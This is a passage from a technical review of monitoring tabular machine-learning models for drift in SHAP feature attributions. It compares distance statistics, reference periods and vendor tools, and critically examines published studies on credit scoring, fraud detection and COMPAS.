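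These measures can show little change while the inputs drift considerably. *CredWise* (2026) compared the global SHAP rankings of a credit-risk model in 2017 and 2018 and found a Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.9959. The top five features were the same in both years, as were nine of the top ten. Yet the distribution of `revol_util`, how much of their revolving credit borrowers were using, had shifted considerably since training. Because the rankings compare only 2017 with 2018, they cannot rule out a change in importance between training and 2017.

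*FMMO* (2026) found both patterns when it added covariate drift to test data. In one experiment, the top features by SHAP value almost always kept their ranks, and even in the worst case 80% of the top ten did, although a classifier trained to recognise drifted inputs detected the change. In another, only one of the top three features kept its rank, and an estimate of the model's performance also raised an alert. The stable ranking in the first experiment may therefore have been correct, since the drift may have had little effect on the model's behaviour.

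### Shares of total importance

A compromise between sizes and ranks is to divide each feature's importance by the total, so that the importances sum to one, and then measure the distance between the two lists of shares. One option is the Jensen–Shannon distance. For lists P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JS = √( ½ Σ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ) )

The Jensen–Shannon distance is zero for identical lists and reaches its maximum when they have nothing in common. Its square is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Comparing shares detects the SAT score's decline in the last row of the table, which NDCG did not detect. However, it cannot detect a change that affects all features equally: if every attribution halves, the scores move closer to the average, but the shares stay the same.

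Cosine similarity, the sum of the products pₖqₖ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, has the same weakness, and the largest features dominate it. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) applied three measures to the same yearly importances. Cosine similarity ranged from 0.991 to 0.998, Kendall's tau from 0.758 to 0.912, and the Jaccard index of the top ten features from 0.818 to 1. An operator who monitored only cosine similarity would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the tau values show that up to 12% of feature pairs had switched order. The paper concludes that the explanations were unstable, but a Jaccard index of 0.818 means that only one of the top ten features had changed, and some of the switched pairs may have been close to tied.

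*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) used the Jensen–Shannon distance to follow a fraud model through 21 months of synthetic card payments. The distances are averages over consecutive months, and each tau is the lowest agreement with the first month.

| Payments included | Distance, fixed model | Lowest tau, fixed model | Distance, retrained monthly | Lowest tau, retrained monthly |
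|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.97 | 0.037 | 0.71 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.89 | 0.061 | 0.72 |
| Fraud only | 0.057 | 0.82 | 0.074 | 0.68 |

Wu concludes that explanations for fraud can move while the overall picture looks stable. This is plausible, since fraud made up about half a percent of the payments and could hardly affect an average over all of them. But the gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The calculation used up to 2,000 payments a month for all traffic but only 258 to 592 for fraud, and smaller samples give larger distances even when nothing has changed. When Wu varied the limit for all traffic, the distance fell from 0.017 with 1,000 payments to 0.012 with 2,000 and 0.009 with 5,000. Pure sampling noise would shrink at close to this rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. At the sample sizes for fraud, the same noise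 would produce a distance of about 0.02 to 0.03, roughly half of the 0.057 measured for fraud.

It still makes sense to compute the statistic separately for the cases that matter most, with equal sample sizes. A fraud team can do this immediately for the highest-scoring 1% of payments, but must wait for reports to do it for payments that were fraudulent. Retraining the model changes which payments are in the highest-scoring 1%, however, so the statistic then reflects both that change and the change in explanations.

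### The distribution of one feature's attributions

All the statistics so far begin by reducing each feature to its average. The alternative is to compare the full distribution of a feature's attributions in the window with that in the reference data. Write F for the cumulative distribution, the share of attributions at or below a given value, and p and q for the shares of reference and live attributions in each bar of a histogram. The usual distances are:

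- **Kolmogorov–Smirnov:** the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, max |F_ref(x) − F_live(x)|.
- **Population stability index (PSI):** Σ (qₖ − pₖ) ln(qₖ/pₖ), long used in credit scoring.
- **Jensen–Shannon:** the formula above, applied to the histogram bars of one feature instead of the shares of many.
- **Wasserstein:** the area between the cumulative distributions, ∫ |F_ref(x) − F_live(x)| dx. This is the average distance the attributions must move to turn one distribution into the other.

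A measure's name does not always match what the software computes. Nigenda and colleagues describe one of Amazon's tests for input drift as a variant of Kolmogorov–Smirnov, but define its distance as the largest difference between two histogram bars. Because this distance ignores order, it suits categories but works badly for attributions, which have an order. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists the same measure, as L-infinity, for categorical data only.

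For example, suppose a feature's attributions fill ten neighbouring histogram bars, with 10% in each, and then every attribution rises by the same amount.

| Rise | Largest bar difference | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 bar |
| 5 bars | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 bars |
| 10 bars | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 10 bars |
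| 20 bars | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 20 bars |

The largest bar difference does not show whether a rise is small or huge. Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Jensen–Shannon reach their maximum once the distributions no longer overlap. The PSI is infinite in every row because some bars are empty in one dataset, so the formula divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Software avoids this by assigning a small share to empty bars, but the result then depends on the size of that share.

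Of the measures in the table, only the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the attributions move further, and it is in units of the score. The others don't depend on those units, so they can be large even for a feature that barely matters. If a feature's attributions all lie within 0.001 points of zero and then all rise to 0.003, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.004 points.

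Google's Δ cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance for the same feature, because moving an attribution by some amount changes its absolute value by at most that amount. The Wasserstein distance therefore registers every change Δ does, as well as the ones Δ misses. It is 3 for the feature that switches from a mix of +3 and −3 to all +3, and 1.8 for the feature that stops moving every score by 1 and starts moving a tenth of them by 10. The Wasserstein distance seems the better default for an individual feature, though Δ is easier to explain to someone who has to act on an alarm.

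The monitor can use any of these distances to test whether the two distributions are identical, but with tens of thousands of decisions a day, such a test will flag shifts too small to matter. Nigenda and colleagues propose instead estimating how likely it is that the window came from a distribution within a distance ε of the reference. The operator sets ε to the largest acceptable shift.

### A classifier that tells live from reference

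No comparison of one feature at a time can reveal a change in how attributions vary together. To find such changes, one can train a second model to guess whether a row of attributions comes from the reference data or the window. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the general procedure:

1. Label every reference row 0 and every live row 1.
2. Shuffle the rows and split them into a training part and a test part.
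3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure how well it predicts the labels in the test part. If nothing has changed, it should do no better than chance.

Testing the classifier on separate rows matters because, with many features, it can always find some accidental difference in the rows it was trained on.

Mougan and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish live rows from reference rows by their attributions, and score it by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen live row a higher score than a randomly chosen reference row, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the classifier cannot separate the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. They use logistic regression, a linear classifier, because its coefficients show which attributions it used to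 separate the two sets.

In one experiment with US census data, a model was trained on Californians in 2014 to predict who had a commute of more than 20 minutes, and its attributions were then computed for each state and Puerto Rico in 2018. The classifier used to distinguish these attributions from those for California in 2014 had the lowest AUC for California in 2018 and the highest for Puerto Rico, where the most important difference was in the attributions of citizenship status. An average or a ranking could have flagged Puerto Rico too, but AUC gives one number for the whole set of attributions, and the classifier's coefficients suggest which features to investigate first.

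Using a linear classifier has a drawback, which the earlier model x1 − x2 illustrates. Its inputs are two coin flips that are independent in the reference data and always agree in live data. With the average score as the baseline, the attributions are x1 − ½ and ½ − x2.

| Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | Share of reference data | Share of live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| +½ | +½ | 25% | 0% |
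| +½ | −½ | 25% | 50% |
| −½ | +½ | 25% | 50% |
| −½ | −½ | 25% | 0% |

A linear classifier scores each row as w₁ times the first attribution plus w₂ times the second. In both datasets, every row is as common as the row with both signs reversed, and reversing both signs reverses the sign of the score. A live row therefore outranks a reference row as often as the other way round, so the AUC is 0.5 whatever the weights. A classifier that can check whether the two attributions cancel gets an AUC of 0.75. The same symmetry argument applies to normally distributed attributions whose averages and spreads stay the same while their correlation changes.

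Mougan and colleagues' linear classifier detected a change in correlation in their own test, but the model in that test multiplied two inputs, so the average attributions changed too.

The symmetry argument also applies to changes in spread, which are a more serious problem for monitoring. If a feature's attributions are evenly split between +1 and −1, and a fault sets half of each group to zero, the feature loses half its importance. Google's Δ would detect that immediately, but a linear classifier would still have an AUC of 0.5. A classifier built from decision trees solves both problems. Adding the absolute values of the attributions as extra inputs solves the second and keeps the coefficients readable.

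Another drawback of AUC is that it depends on the classifier. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) distinguishes the best accuracy any classifier could achieve from the accuracy of the one trained, which may be lower. An AUC of 0.5 can therefore mean either that nothing has changed or that the classifier was too weak to detect the change.

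The guide also warns that small differences in every dimension can add up to a surprisingly high AUC. If one normally distributed attribution shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, the best possible AUC is 0.53, but if 100 independent ones each shift by that much, it rises to 0.76. The classifier can also use shifts in features with tiny attributions, so a high AUC is a poor measure of how far the scores have moved. AUC works best as a general check alongside a per-feature distance in score units.

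### Grouping features and choosing a class

Any of these statistics also works on the total attribution of a group of related features. Google Cloud suggests combining `grade`, `sub_grade` and `purpose` in a lending model into a single loan attribution. Summing attributions over the dimensions of an embedding (a list of numbers that represents something like a piece of text) likewise gives one attribution for the whole embedding.

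To measure the importance of a group of features, the monitor should add their signed attributions within each decision before taking absolute values and averaging across decisions. If grade contributes +3 to a score and sub-grade contributes −2, the group moved the score by 1 point, but adding the two features' global importances would count that as 5.

A model that sorts cases into classes produces a separate score for each class, so the operator must also decide which score to explain. Taly and Sato recommend explaining the score for the class the model predicted in each case, which is usually the highest. They consider it reasonable to explain the score for one class, such as "fraud", every time if later steps use only that score.

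With two classes, always explaining the same one is safer. The probability of "legitimate" is one minus the probability of "fraud", so its attributions are the same numbers with the signs reversed. If the monitor explains whichever class the model chose, a rise in the share of payments called fraud will reverse the signs in more rows. This doesn't affect an average of absolute values, but a Wasserstein distance or a classifier will register the reversals as a shift. With three or more classes, explaining the chosen class makes even the average absolute attribution depend on how often the model chooses each one. Amazon's monitor avoids this by computing a separate NDCG for each class.

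### The state of the tools

Amazon's alert does not show which feature caused it. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the record contains the class, the method and a message such as "Feature attribution drift 0.7639720923277322 exceeds threshold 0.9". This wording is confusing because the alert fires when the score falls *below* 0.9. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, the monitor also publishes each feature's global SHAP value to Amazon's general monitoring service, where an operator can check which feature's importance has changed. An alarm on those values would work much like Google's Δ and would catch changes that NDCG misses.

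Only existing customers can still use this monitor, SageMaker Model Monitor. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says that a combination of open-source code and other Amazon services offers "equivalent and expanded functionality", including for feature attribution drift. But its instructions cover replacements for monitoring data quality, model quality and bias, not attributions. The software it suggests, Evidently, computes the PSI and Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics for the input features. A team that wants to keep monitoring attributions would have to compute SHAP values itself and could then feed them to Evidently as if they were inputs.

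Google's Model Monitoring is still available and is not on Google Cloud's list of deprecated products. Version 1 is the supported release, and version 2, still a preview, lists feature attribution as one of its three monitoring objectives. Both versions rely on a separate product, Vertex Explainable AI, to compute the attributions. Google Cloud deprecated that product on March 16, 2026, and will shut it down on March 16, 2027, recommending the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries as alternatives. Unless Google connects the monitor to another source of attributions, the attribution objective will presumably stop working when Vertex Explainable AI shuts down. An organisation that starts now would do better to compute and store the attributions itself, which also lets it choose a better statistic than either vendor's.

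## Choosing the reference for expected behaviour

Every statistic in the previous section measures a distance from the reference data, so whether a window looks anomalous depends on which reference the operator chooses. For example, an invented lender has a model that uses income. The average absolute attribution of income is 11 points on the model's training rows and 10 points on rows held out of training. In live use, it starts at 10 in January and falls by 0.1 a month, but Christmas borrowing raises it by 1.5 points each December, for that month only. In the second year, it is 7.8 in November and 9.2 in December, and a monitor would compute the following differences.

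| Reference | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Held-out rows | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| First month of live use | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Previous month | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Same month last year | −1.2 | −1.2 |

All of these numbers are correct, but in December they don't even agree on whether income has gained or lost importance.

### Training data and held-out data

Training data are the usual reference. Amazon's monitor uses them, Google's offers them as an option, and Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* requires them for attribution drift. They exist before launch, so a monitor can detect on the first day that the live pipeline prepares a feature differently from the training pipeline.

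The main drawback is overfitting. A model can fit chance patterns in its training rows, and its attributions on those rows then partly reflect what it has memorised. Features with many distinct values are most at risk because they give a tree many places to split. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) describes a model of Titanic survival in which SHAP assigned importance to the passenger ID, an arbitrary number. The spurious importance disappeared when the calculation used only rows left out of each tree's training and multiplied each attribution by the outcome before averaging. *LLpowershap* (2024) used a variant of SHAP that divides the model's error, instead of its score, among the features, and found that noise features got lower values on test data than on training data.

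Both of these results use the true outcomes, which an importance monitor doesn't have. A model that has learned to use passenger IDs will go on using them for new passengers, so held-out rows alone would probably not bring the importance of the ID down to zero. Monitoring doesn't require it to be zero, because the live attributions will contain the same noise. Held-out rows are the better reference because, like live cases, they weren't used to fit the model. Microsoft recommends validation data, which are held-out rows, as the reference for predictions. Attributions add up to the prediction, so they should probably have the same reference.

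A lender's held-out rows still differ from the applications its live model scores. The labelled loans are at least a year old and include only applicants the lender approved, while the live model scores everyone who applies. Some of the difference between live and reference attributions is therefore present from the start and isn't caused by a fault. Any fault already present in either kind of historical data will also look normal.

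### A fixed period or a rolling one

A fixed period soon after launch, such as the first month, avoids the mismatch because its cases come from the same applicant population and pipeline as later ones. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed reference to look for drift in a table of input data from the online retailer Trendyol, partly because it needs much less computation than a moving one. But one month covers only one season, and any fault present since launch becomes part of expected behaviour. Comparing the first month with held-out data before adopting it as the reference would catch most such faults.

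A rolling reference, which moves forward with the window, can hide slow drift indefinitely. Microsoft's documentation describes a setting that compares seven days of live data with roughly the 24 days before them. Microsoft allows this for inputs and predictions but not for attributions, whereas Google allows it for attributions too. If a feature's importance falls steadily by 0.01 points a day, the averages for the two periods differ by 0.155 points every week, because the midpoints of the periods are 15.5 days apart. The difference is still 0.155 points after a year, when importance has fallen by 3.65 points.

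A rolling reference also eventually hides sudden faults. Suppose a monitor compares each day with the previous 30, and a fault halves a feature's importance. The monitor shows the full drop on the first day. After 15 days, half of the reference days contain the fault, so the measured difference has halved. After 30 days it is zero, even if the fault is still there. Repairing the fault would then look like a new shift.

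A growing reference keeps its starting date and adds each new case. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists it alongside fixed and sliding references. Under steady drift, its average lags behind current behaviour, so the monitor registers about half of the total change. According to the same survey, a badly chosen split between reference and window can hide a drift, because both are averages over time, but the survey also cites theoretical work suggesting that this rarely matters in practice.

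Window length involves a similar trade-off. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), which covers detectors that track a model's errors, notes that small windows are better at catching sudden drift but may miss gradual changes, while large ones may miss rapid drift. Most operators would do well to compare against both a fixed and a rolling reference. The second comparison adds little computation, because most of the computation goes into the attributions, which both comparisons share.

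### The same season last year

Comparing December with the previous December removes the Christmas effect, which is why the last row of the table shows the same decline in both months. But the comparison also hides anything else that recurs every year, including faults such as a year-end batch job that always fails.

It also carries over whatever was unusual about last year. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* reports that far fewer patients came to emergency departments in the first wave of COVID-19, and a much larger share of them needed admission. The model's AUC for predicting admission fell from 0.856 to 0.83. A hospital that used spring 2020 as its reference for spring 2021 would have taken pandemic conditions as normal, so it would have flagged the recovery as an anomaly.

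The current model often wasn't in service a year ago. Since attributions don't require outcomes, the operator can run the current model on last year's logged inputs and use the resulting attributions as the reference. But if the model was trained on those cases, the overfitting problem returns.

### The fraud audit

Wu's audit of a fraud model, from the previous section, used both a rolling and a fixed reference. The payment data came from Sparkov, a public synthetic dataset covering January 2019 to December 2020. Wu trained a model on the first three months, left it unchanged, and computed one importance vector, scaled to sum to one, for each of the remaining 21 months. The distances between consecutive months' vectors averaged 0.012 for all traffic, 0.043 for the highest-scoring 1% and 0.057 for fraud.

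A month-to-month distance can miss slow drift, but Kendall's tau can detect it here because it compares each month with the first. Its lowest values mean that at most about 1.5% of feature pairs had switched order for all traffic, 5.5% for the top 1% and 9% for fraud. Importance for all traffic was therefore stable relative to both the previous month and the first month.

Teams should monitor the cases that people act on. Fraud analysts review the highest-scoring payments, and importance moved more there than in the traffic as a whole. The evidence is better for the top 1% of payments by score than for fraud, where sampling noise may account for about half of the distance. A monitor can also pick out the top 1% without waiting for fraud labels. The dataset holds about 1.85 million payments over 24 months, so the top 1% is roughly 770 a month. Going by Wu's checks on all traffic, noise at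 that sample size would produce a distance of about 0.02, less than half of the 0.043 measured. The reference for the top 1% should be the highest-scoring 1% of an earlier period, since high-scoring payments differ from ordinary ones even when nothing has changed.

The second lesson is that a threshold set on a fixed model can be too low for a retrained one. When Wu retrained the model every month on all the data so far, the average distance for all traffic rose from 0.012 to 0.037, and the share of switched pairs reached about 15%. If an operator had set a threshold of 0.03 by watching the fixed model, the average month would exceed it. Some of the increase may come from the SHAP baseline, which Wu's version takes from each model's own training data.

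Wu calls the audit exploratory and leaves open how an operator should refresh the reference. The payments are synthetic, so the audit can't show how feature importance changes when real criminals adapt their methods in response to being caught.

### The credit study

*CredWise* seems to suggest the opposite. It trained a model on loans that the platform Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2016, and the importance rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a Spearman correlation of 0.996. The rankings hardly changed even though much of the drift in `revol_util`, borrowers' use of their revolving credit, seems to have happened between those two years. The feature's population stability index, which compares each year with the training data, rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018.

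They may have been right not to. The model's AUC was 0.709 in 2017 and 0.711 in 2018, so it separated good borrowers from bad ones about equally well in both years. But precision, the share of predicted defaults that did default, fell from 35% to 26%, largely because the default rate fell from 23.1% to 15.8%. A lender that refused everyone above a fixed score would have turned away more good borrowers for each bad one, and the importance ranking would not have shown this change.

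The 2018 loans are also an odd sample, because the study kept only loans that borrowers had repaid in full or the lender had written off. Many loans from 2018 were presumably still running, which would explain why that year contributes only 56,311 loans, compared with 169,300 for 2017. Loans that finish early differ from other loans, so some of the drift may come from the selection. In a more extreme case, Pullu and colleagues sampled the reference and the current data differently, and one test raised an alarm on every batch, with or without drift, because of columns that resembled record IDs. The reference and the window have to go through the same selection.

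### Resetting the reference after retraining

Retraining can change feature importance even if the world hasn't changed, because correlated features can swap ranks. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with the same seed on different 80% samples of one medical dataset, and 45 pairs of features had unstable rankings, compared with 67 when only the seed varied. In a set of Lending Club loans, however, all three correlated pairs they found kept their order.

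An operator can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of new data:

1. Run the old and new models on the same recent held-out cases, with the same SHAP background. Any difference in importance then comes from the models.
2. Have someone review that difference before the new model goes live.
3. Use the new model's attributions on those cases as the new reference.

When an owner retrains a model every month, resetting the reference each time hides slow drift, much as a rolling window does. To see how far the model has moved in total, the owner can keep the results of the first step from every update and add them up.

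Retraining less often also helps. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of use and found that monthly retraining was no worse than weekly and took 75% less computation. Monthly retraining would mean about 60 resets over those five years instead of 260.

### Expectations that people write down

All the references so far describe the model's past behaviour. If the model has always relied on something it shouldn't, live data will match the reference and trigger no alarm. The Titanic model, for example, would pass as long as passenger IDs stayed equally important. A written expectation is a rule about what the model ought to do. It doesn't need to be reset after retraining, and it can catch this kind of problem if someone thought of it beforehand.

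#### Required signs

A lender may require that higher debts never lower the predicted risk. Then, if one applicant's debts rise and nothing else changes, the attribution of debts must not fall. With a fixed background, a model that meets this requirement always passes this test, because the applicant's own debts enter the Shapley formula only through scores that never fall as debts rise. The attribution can still be negative, and should be for an applicant with unusually low debts.

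Conditional attributions can fail the test even when the model is sound. For the model x1 − 3·x2 with a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs, the conditional formula given earlier makes the attribution of x1 equal to −0.2·x1 − 0.4·x2. With x2 fixed, this attribution falls as x1 rises, although the model's score rises. Changing the input and recomputing the score is a more direct check and needs no attributions. Someone who knows the subject, such as a credit officer or a clinician, should justify any required sign with a reason that doesn't depend on the training data.

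#### Caps on suspected proxies

A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, so an organisation may cap how much it contributes to scores. But average importance is a poor measure of harm to a group. If the postcode lowers scores by 5 points for the 10% of applicants who live in one district and has no effect on the rest, its average importance is only 0.5 points, which a cap of 1 point would allow. Averaging the signed attributions separately for each district would reveal the 5-point reduction.

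Caraker and colleagues prove that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, because the result can depend on the training seed. A postcode's attribution could exceed its cap after one retraining and stay within it after the next, as a correlated feature takes over its role. Capping the summed attribution of the correlated group is safer.

The right value for the cap depends on the law and on whether the organisation has a legitimate reason to use the feature, so it can't be found in a dataset. The legal or compliance team has to justify the value, with the data scientists advising on what it measures.

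#### Features that must not matter

Record IDs and row numbers should have no influence, and the engineer who owns the data can usually confirm which fields they are. For a trait that the law forbids a lender to use, the justification has to come from a lawyer. In either case, the best remedy is to remove the feature from the model, but the rule is still useful for checking that nobody has put it back.

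For tree models, a feature that no tree uses gets an attribution of exactly zero, so a non-zero attribution means that the model uses the feature somewhere. However, *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) showed that TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree models, gives non-zero attributions to features that played no part in an individual prediction. This happens because the formula also averages over cases in which other features are missing, and the feature may matter in those. If a rule used TreeSHAP to check that postcode had no effect on an applicant's score, it would therefore produce false alarms.

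If a feature has to stay in the model but should have a negligible effect, someone has to define "negligible". One option is to use the method in *LLpowershap*, which adds five columns of random numbers to the data and takes the highest importance among them as the level that noise can reach. An operator could do this in a test copy of the model. The comparison is fairest if the random columns have about as many distinct values as the feature, since *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) treats inflated importance as a particular problem of uninformative features with many distinct values.

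## How well importance monitors detect harmful change

The owner of an importance monitor needs to know how often it raises an alarm when the model's errors rise, and how often it raises one when they don't. Measuring both requires an experiment with harmful shifts, harmless shifts and periods with no shift. The experiment should also run monitors that need less computation on the same data, because attributions take a lot of computation and may only reveal changes that a check on the inputs or scores has already found. Most published experiments leave out at least one of these parts.

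### Detecting a new group in the data

Mougan and colleagues compared their method with input and prediction monitors on the Adult Income dataset, a public set of US income records. They trained a model on white respondents only, then gave it batches in which a growing share of people came from a group absent from the training data, such as Black respondents. The features did not include race. For each batch, they computed seven alternative statistics and their own, which is the AUC of a classifier trained to distinguish live attributions from reference attributions. They scored each statistic by its correlation with the share of people from the new group, where 1 means that the statistic rises in a straight line as that share grows.

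They used the same score in a synthetic test, where the target was x1·x2 + x3 and the correlation between x1 and x2 rose from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each statistic followed that rise.

| What the monitor compares | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees | Synthetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Inputs one at a time, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
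| Inputs together, with a classifier | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Predictions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Importance rankings, NDCG | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

On the real data, a simple test on each input worked as well as monitoring the attributions, and the researchers call the difference insignificant. The synthetic test was the only one where monitoring the attributions worked better than monitoring the inputs, and part of that advantage probably comes from the choice of classifier. Linear classifiers can miss a change in correlation, which would explain the 0.18 if the researchers also used logistic regression on the inputs.

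The Wasserstein distance between predictions did nearly as well as the attributions in every column. An operator who added a check on the scores to the usual input checks would therefore have caught both kinds of change in these tests without computing attributions. The NDCG statistic, which Amazon's monitor uses, did worst on the logistic regression model.

A correlation does not show how many newcomers would trigger an alarm, or how often an alarm would sound without any. When Mougan Navarro made Asian respondents half of the batch, the classifier's AUC ranged only from 0.52 to 0.63 across 42 combinations of model and classifier. An AUC of 0.5 means no detectable difference. The values were lowest when the monitored model was a single decision tree, and trees only one or two levels deep showed practically no shift. Such trees use very few inputs, so most of the differences between groups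 do not affect their attributions.

None of these tests measured whether the model's errors rose, and Mougan and colleagues don't claim that their method can predict that.

### Stable rankings and falling accuracy

*FMMO* measures performance directly. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model on each of five datasets, then added noise to the test inputs and compared the AUC and SHAP rankings before and after. One kind of noise was normally distributed. The other multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it. They also trained on consumer spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested on data from 2020, without adding noise. In total, they tested 22 combinations of model, dataset and drift.

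In the most worrying result, normally distributed noise in the synthetic dataset cut the random forest's AUC from 0.947 to 0.846, but nine of the top ten SHAP features, including the top five, kept their exact positions. An operator who watched only the leading features would have seen no sign that the model had got much worse. On the spending data, the boosted model's AUC fell by 0.06 with no change in its top five features, although two of its top ten dropped out.

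The type of drift helps explain this. Adding noise to recorded incomes makes them worse evidence about outcomes, which still depend on the true incomes. *FMMO* calls this covariate drift, but it is also concept drift because it changes how the outcome depends on the recorded inputs. The model still uses the recorded inputs exactly as before, and there is no reason to expect noise of the same size on every numerical feature to move any particular feature up or down the ranking.

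The paper concludes that SHAP rankings can be misleadingly stable. They can, but its full results are kinder to SHAP than that conclusion. Sorting all 22 combinations by whether the top five changed gives these counts:

| SHAP top five | AUC fell by less than 2 points | AUC fell by more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same features, same order | 7 | 2 |
| Any change | 4 | 9 |

The top five features changed in 9 of the 11 cases with a large drop and in 4 of the 11 with a small one. No drop lay between 1.4 and 2.6 points, so any cutoff in that range would give the same counts. In most cases where the ranking was stable, the drop was small. On German Credit, for example, the random forest's AUC stayed at 0.757 under normally distributed noise. SHAP rankings also changed sharply in some of the worst failures. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the random forest's AUC fell by 9 points,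 and only one of its top three features stayed in the top three.

These counts are only a rough guide, since most datasets appear in four of the combinations. The alarm rule is also very sensitive because any change of order triggers it. Two nearly tied features could easily swap places on fresh data with no drift, but *FMMO* doesn't test the rule on such data. It also doesn't test a monitor that tracks the size of attributions, which might have caught the synthetic failure if the noise had spread the attributions out without reordering them.

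The paper proposes a combined monitor that raises an alarm if any of several checks fails. Besides SHAP, the checks include a drift detector on the inputs, an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence, and a surrogate model, which is a simple decision tree trained to imitate the main model. The combined monitor raised an alarm in all 22 cases, including the German Credit case where the AUC had not changed. Every case contained drift, so all of these alarms were correct for detecting drift, but an alarm that is always on would have detected harm equally well.

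Much of this comes from the surrogate tree, whose top five features changed order in every case. Lowering the required agreement from 100% to 70% would still have left all 22 alarms. Decision trees are sensitive to small changes in their training data, so the obvious next test is to train the surrogate on two samples with no drift and see whether its top five features still change order. Zafar and his co-authors acknowledge that they concentrated on catching true drift, and that false alarms could cause alert fatigue.

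### Fraud detection with real drift

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, found a similar pattern without adding noise. The study applied an Isolation Forest to IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments. This model scores a payment as more unusual the more easily random splits separate it from the rest, and it does not use fraud labels. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60% of payments and ran it unchanged on the rest, divided into four consecutive windows of 59,054 payments each.

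The area under the model's precision-recall curve, which measures how well high scores pick out fraud, fell by 46% between the first window and the last. Yet the feature importance rankings in neighbouring windows had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83, and the top five features' share of total importance only fell from 18% to 17%.

It is hard to say how stable these rankings were. Comparing each window with its neighbour can hide a slow drift, and there is no figure for two samples from the same period, so 0.81 could reflect the usual sampling noise or a real change. The fraud rate also fell from 4.3% to 3.8%, which by itself lowers the area under the precision-recall curve. But for a model that guesses at random, that area equals the fraud rate, so the lower rate should explain a drop of about 13%, not 46%.

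An importance alarm might not have helped much anyway. Ozechi also trained a random forest on the fraud labels, and its performance did not fall significantly over the same windows. Fraud was still predictable from the inputs, but it was no longer unusual in the way an Isolation Forest detects. Retraining the Isolation Forest on later windows improved the area under the precision-recall curve by only 1% to 9%, and the retrained models declined just as steeply. The right response to an alarm would have been to switch to a different type of model, which is a much bigger decision than retraining.

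Ozechi was mainly interested in fidelity, meaning whether the features listed in an explanation drive the score. To test it, he replaced each payment's five most important features with their median values from the training data and measured how far the score moved. It moved by 3.5% in the first window and 3.2% in the last, so fidelity fell modestly, by about 9%. The listed features still mattered far more than randomly chosen ones.

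Ozechi also tested whether explanations from the original model still apply after the model is updated. When he replaced the input features those explanations identified, the updated models' scores moved 72% to 77% as far as when he used the updated models' own explanations. The gap did not widen over the four windows. A company that keeps using stored explanations after an update therefore has a partly accurate account of its new model, but it should not give that account to a customer as the reason for a decision. These results come from one dataset, one type of detector and one attribution method designed for that type of detector.

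### Errors that fall on one group

*FMMO* includes another test on COMPAS, a public dataset about criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. The researchers altered the age and race columns and measured the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend that the model flagged as likely to reoffend.

| Drift in age and race | False positives, protected group | False positives, privileged group |
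|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 10.2% |
| Weak | 44.5% | 13.2% |
| Strong | 70.4% | 36.2% |

Under strong drift, accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points in each group, yet the model wrongly flagged most of the protected group's non-reoffenders. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the drift, so a monitor limited to the top five could not have detected a change in its importance. The surrogate tree ranked age in its top five before the drift but not after.

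The paper presents this mainly as a growing disparity, and the gap between the groups did widen, from 27.7 to 34.2 percentage points. In relative terms, though, the privileged group fared worse, because its rate rose to 3.6 times its original level while the protected group's rose to 1.9 times. Both groups were seriously harmed, and whether the model became more discriminatory depends on whether one thinks the absolute or the relative measure is right.

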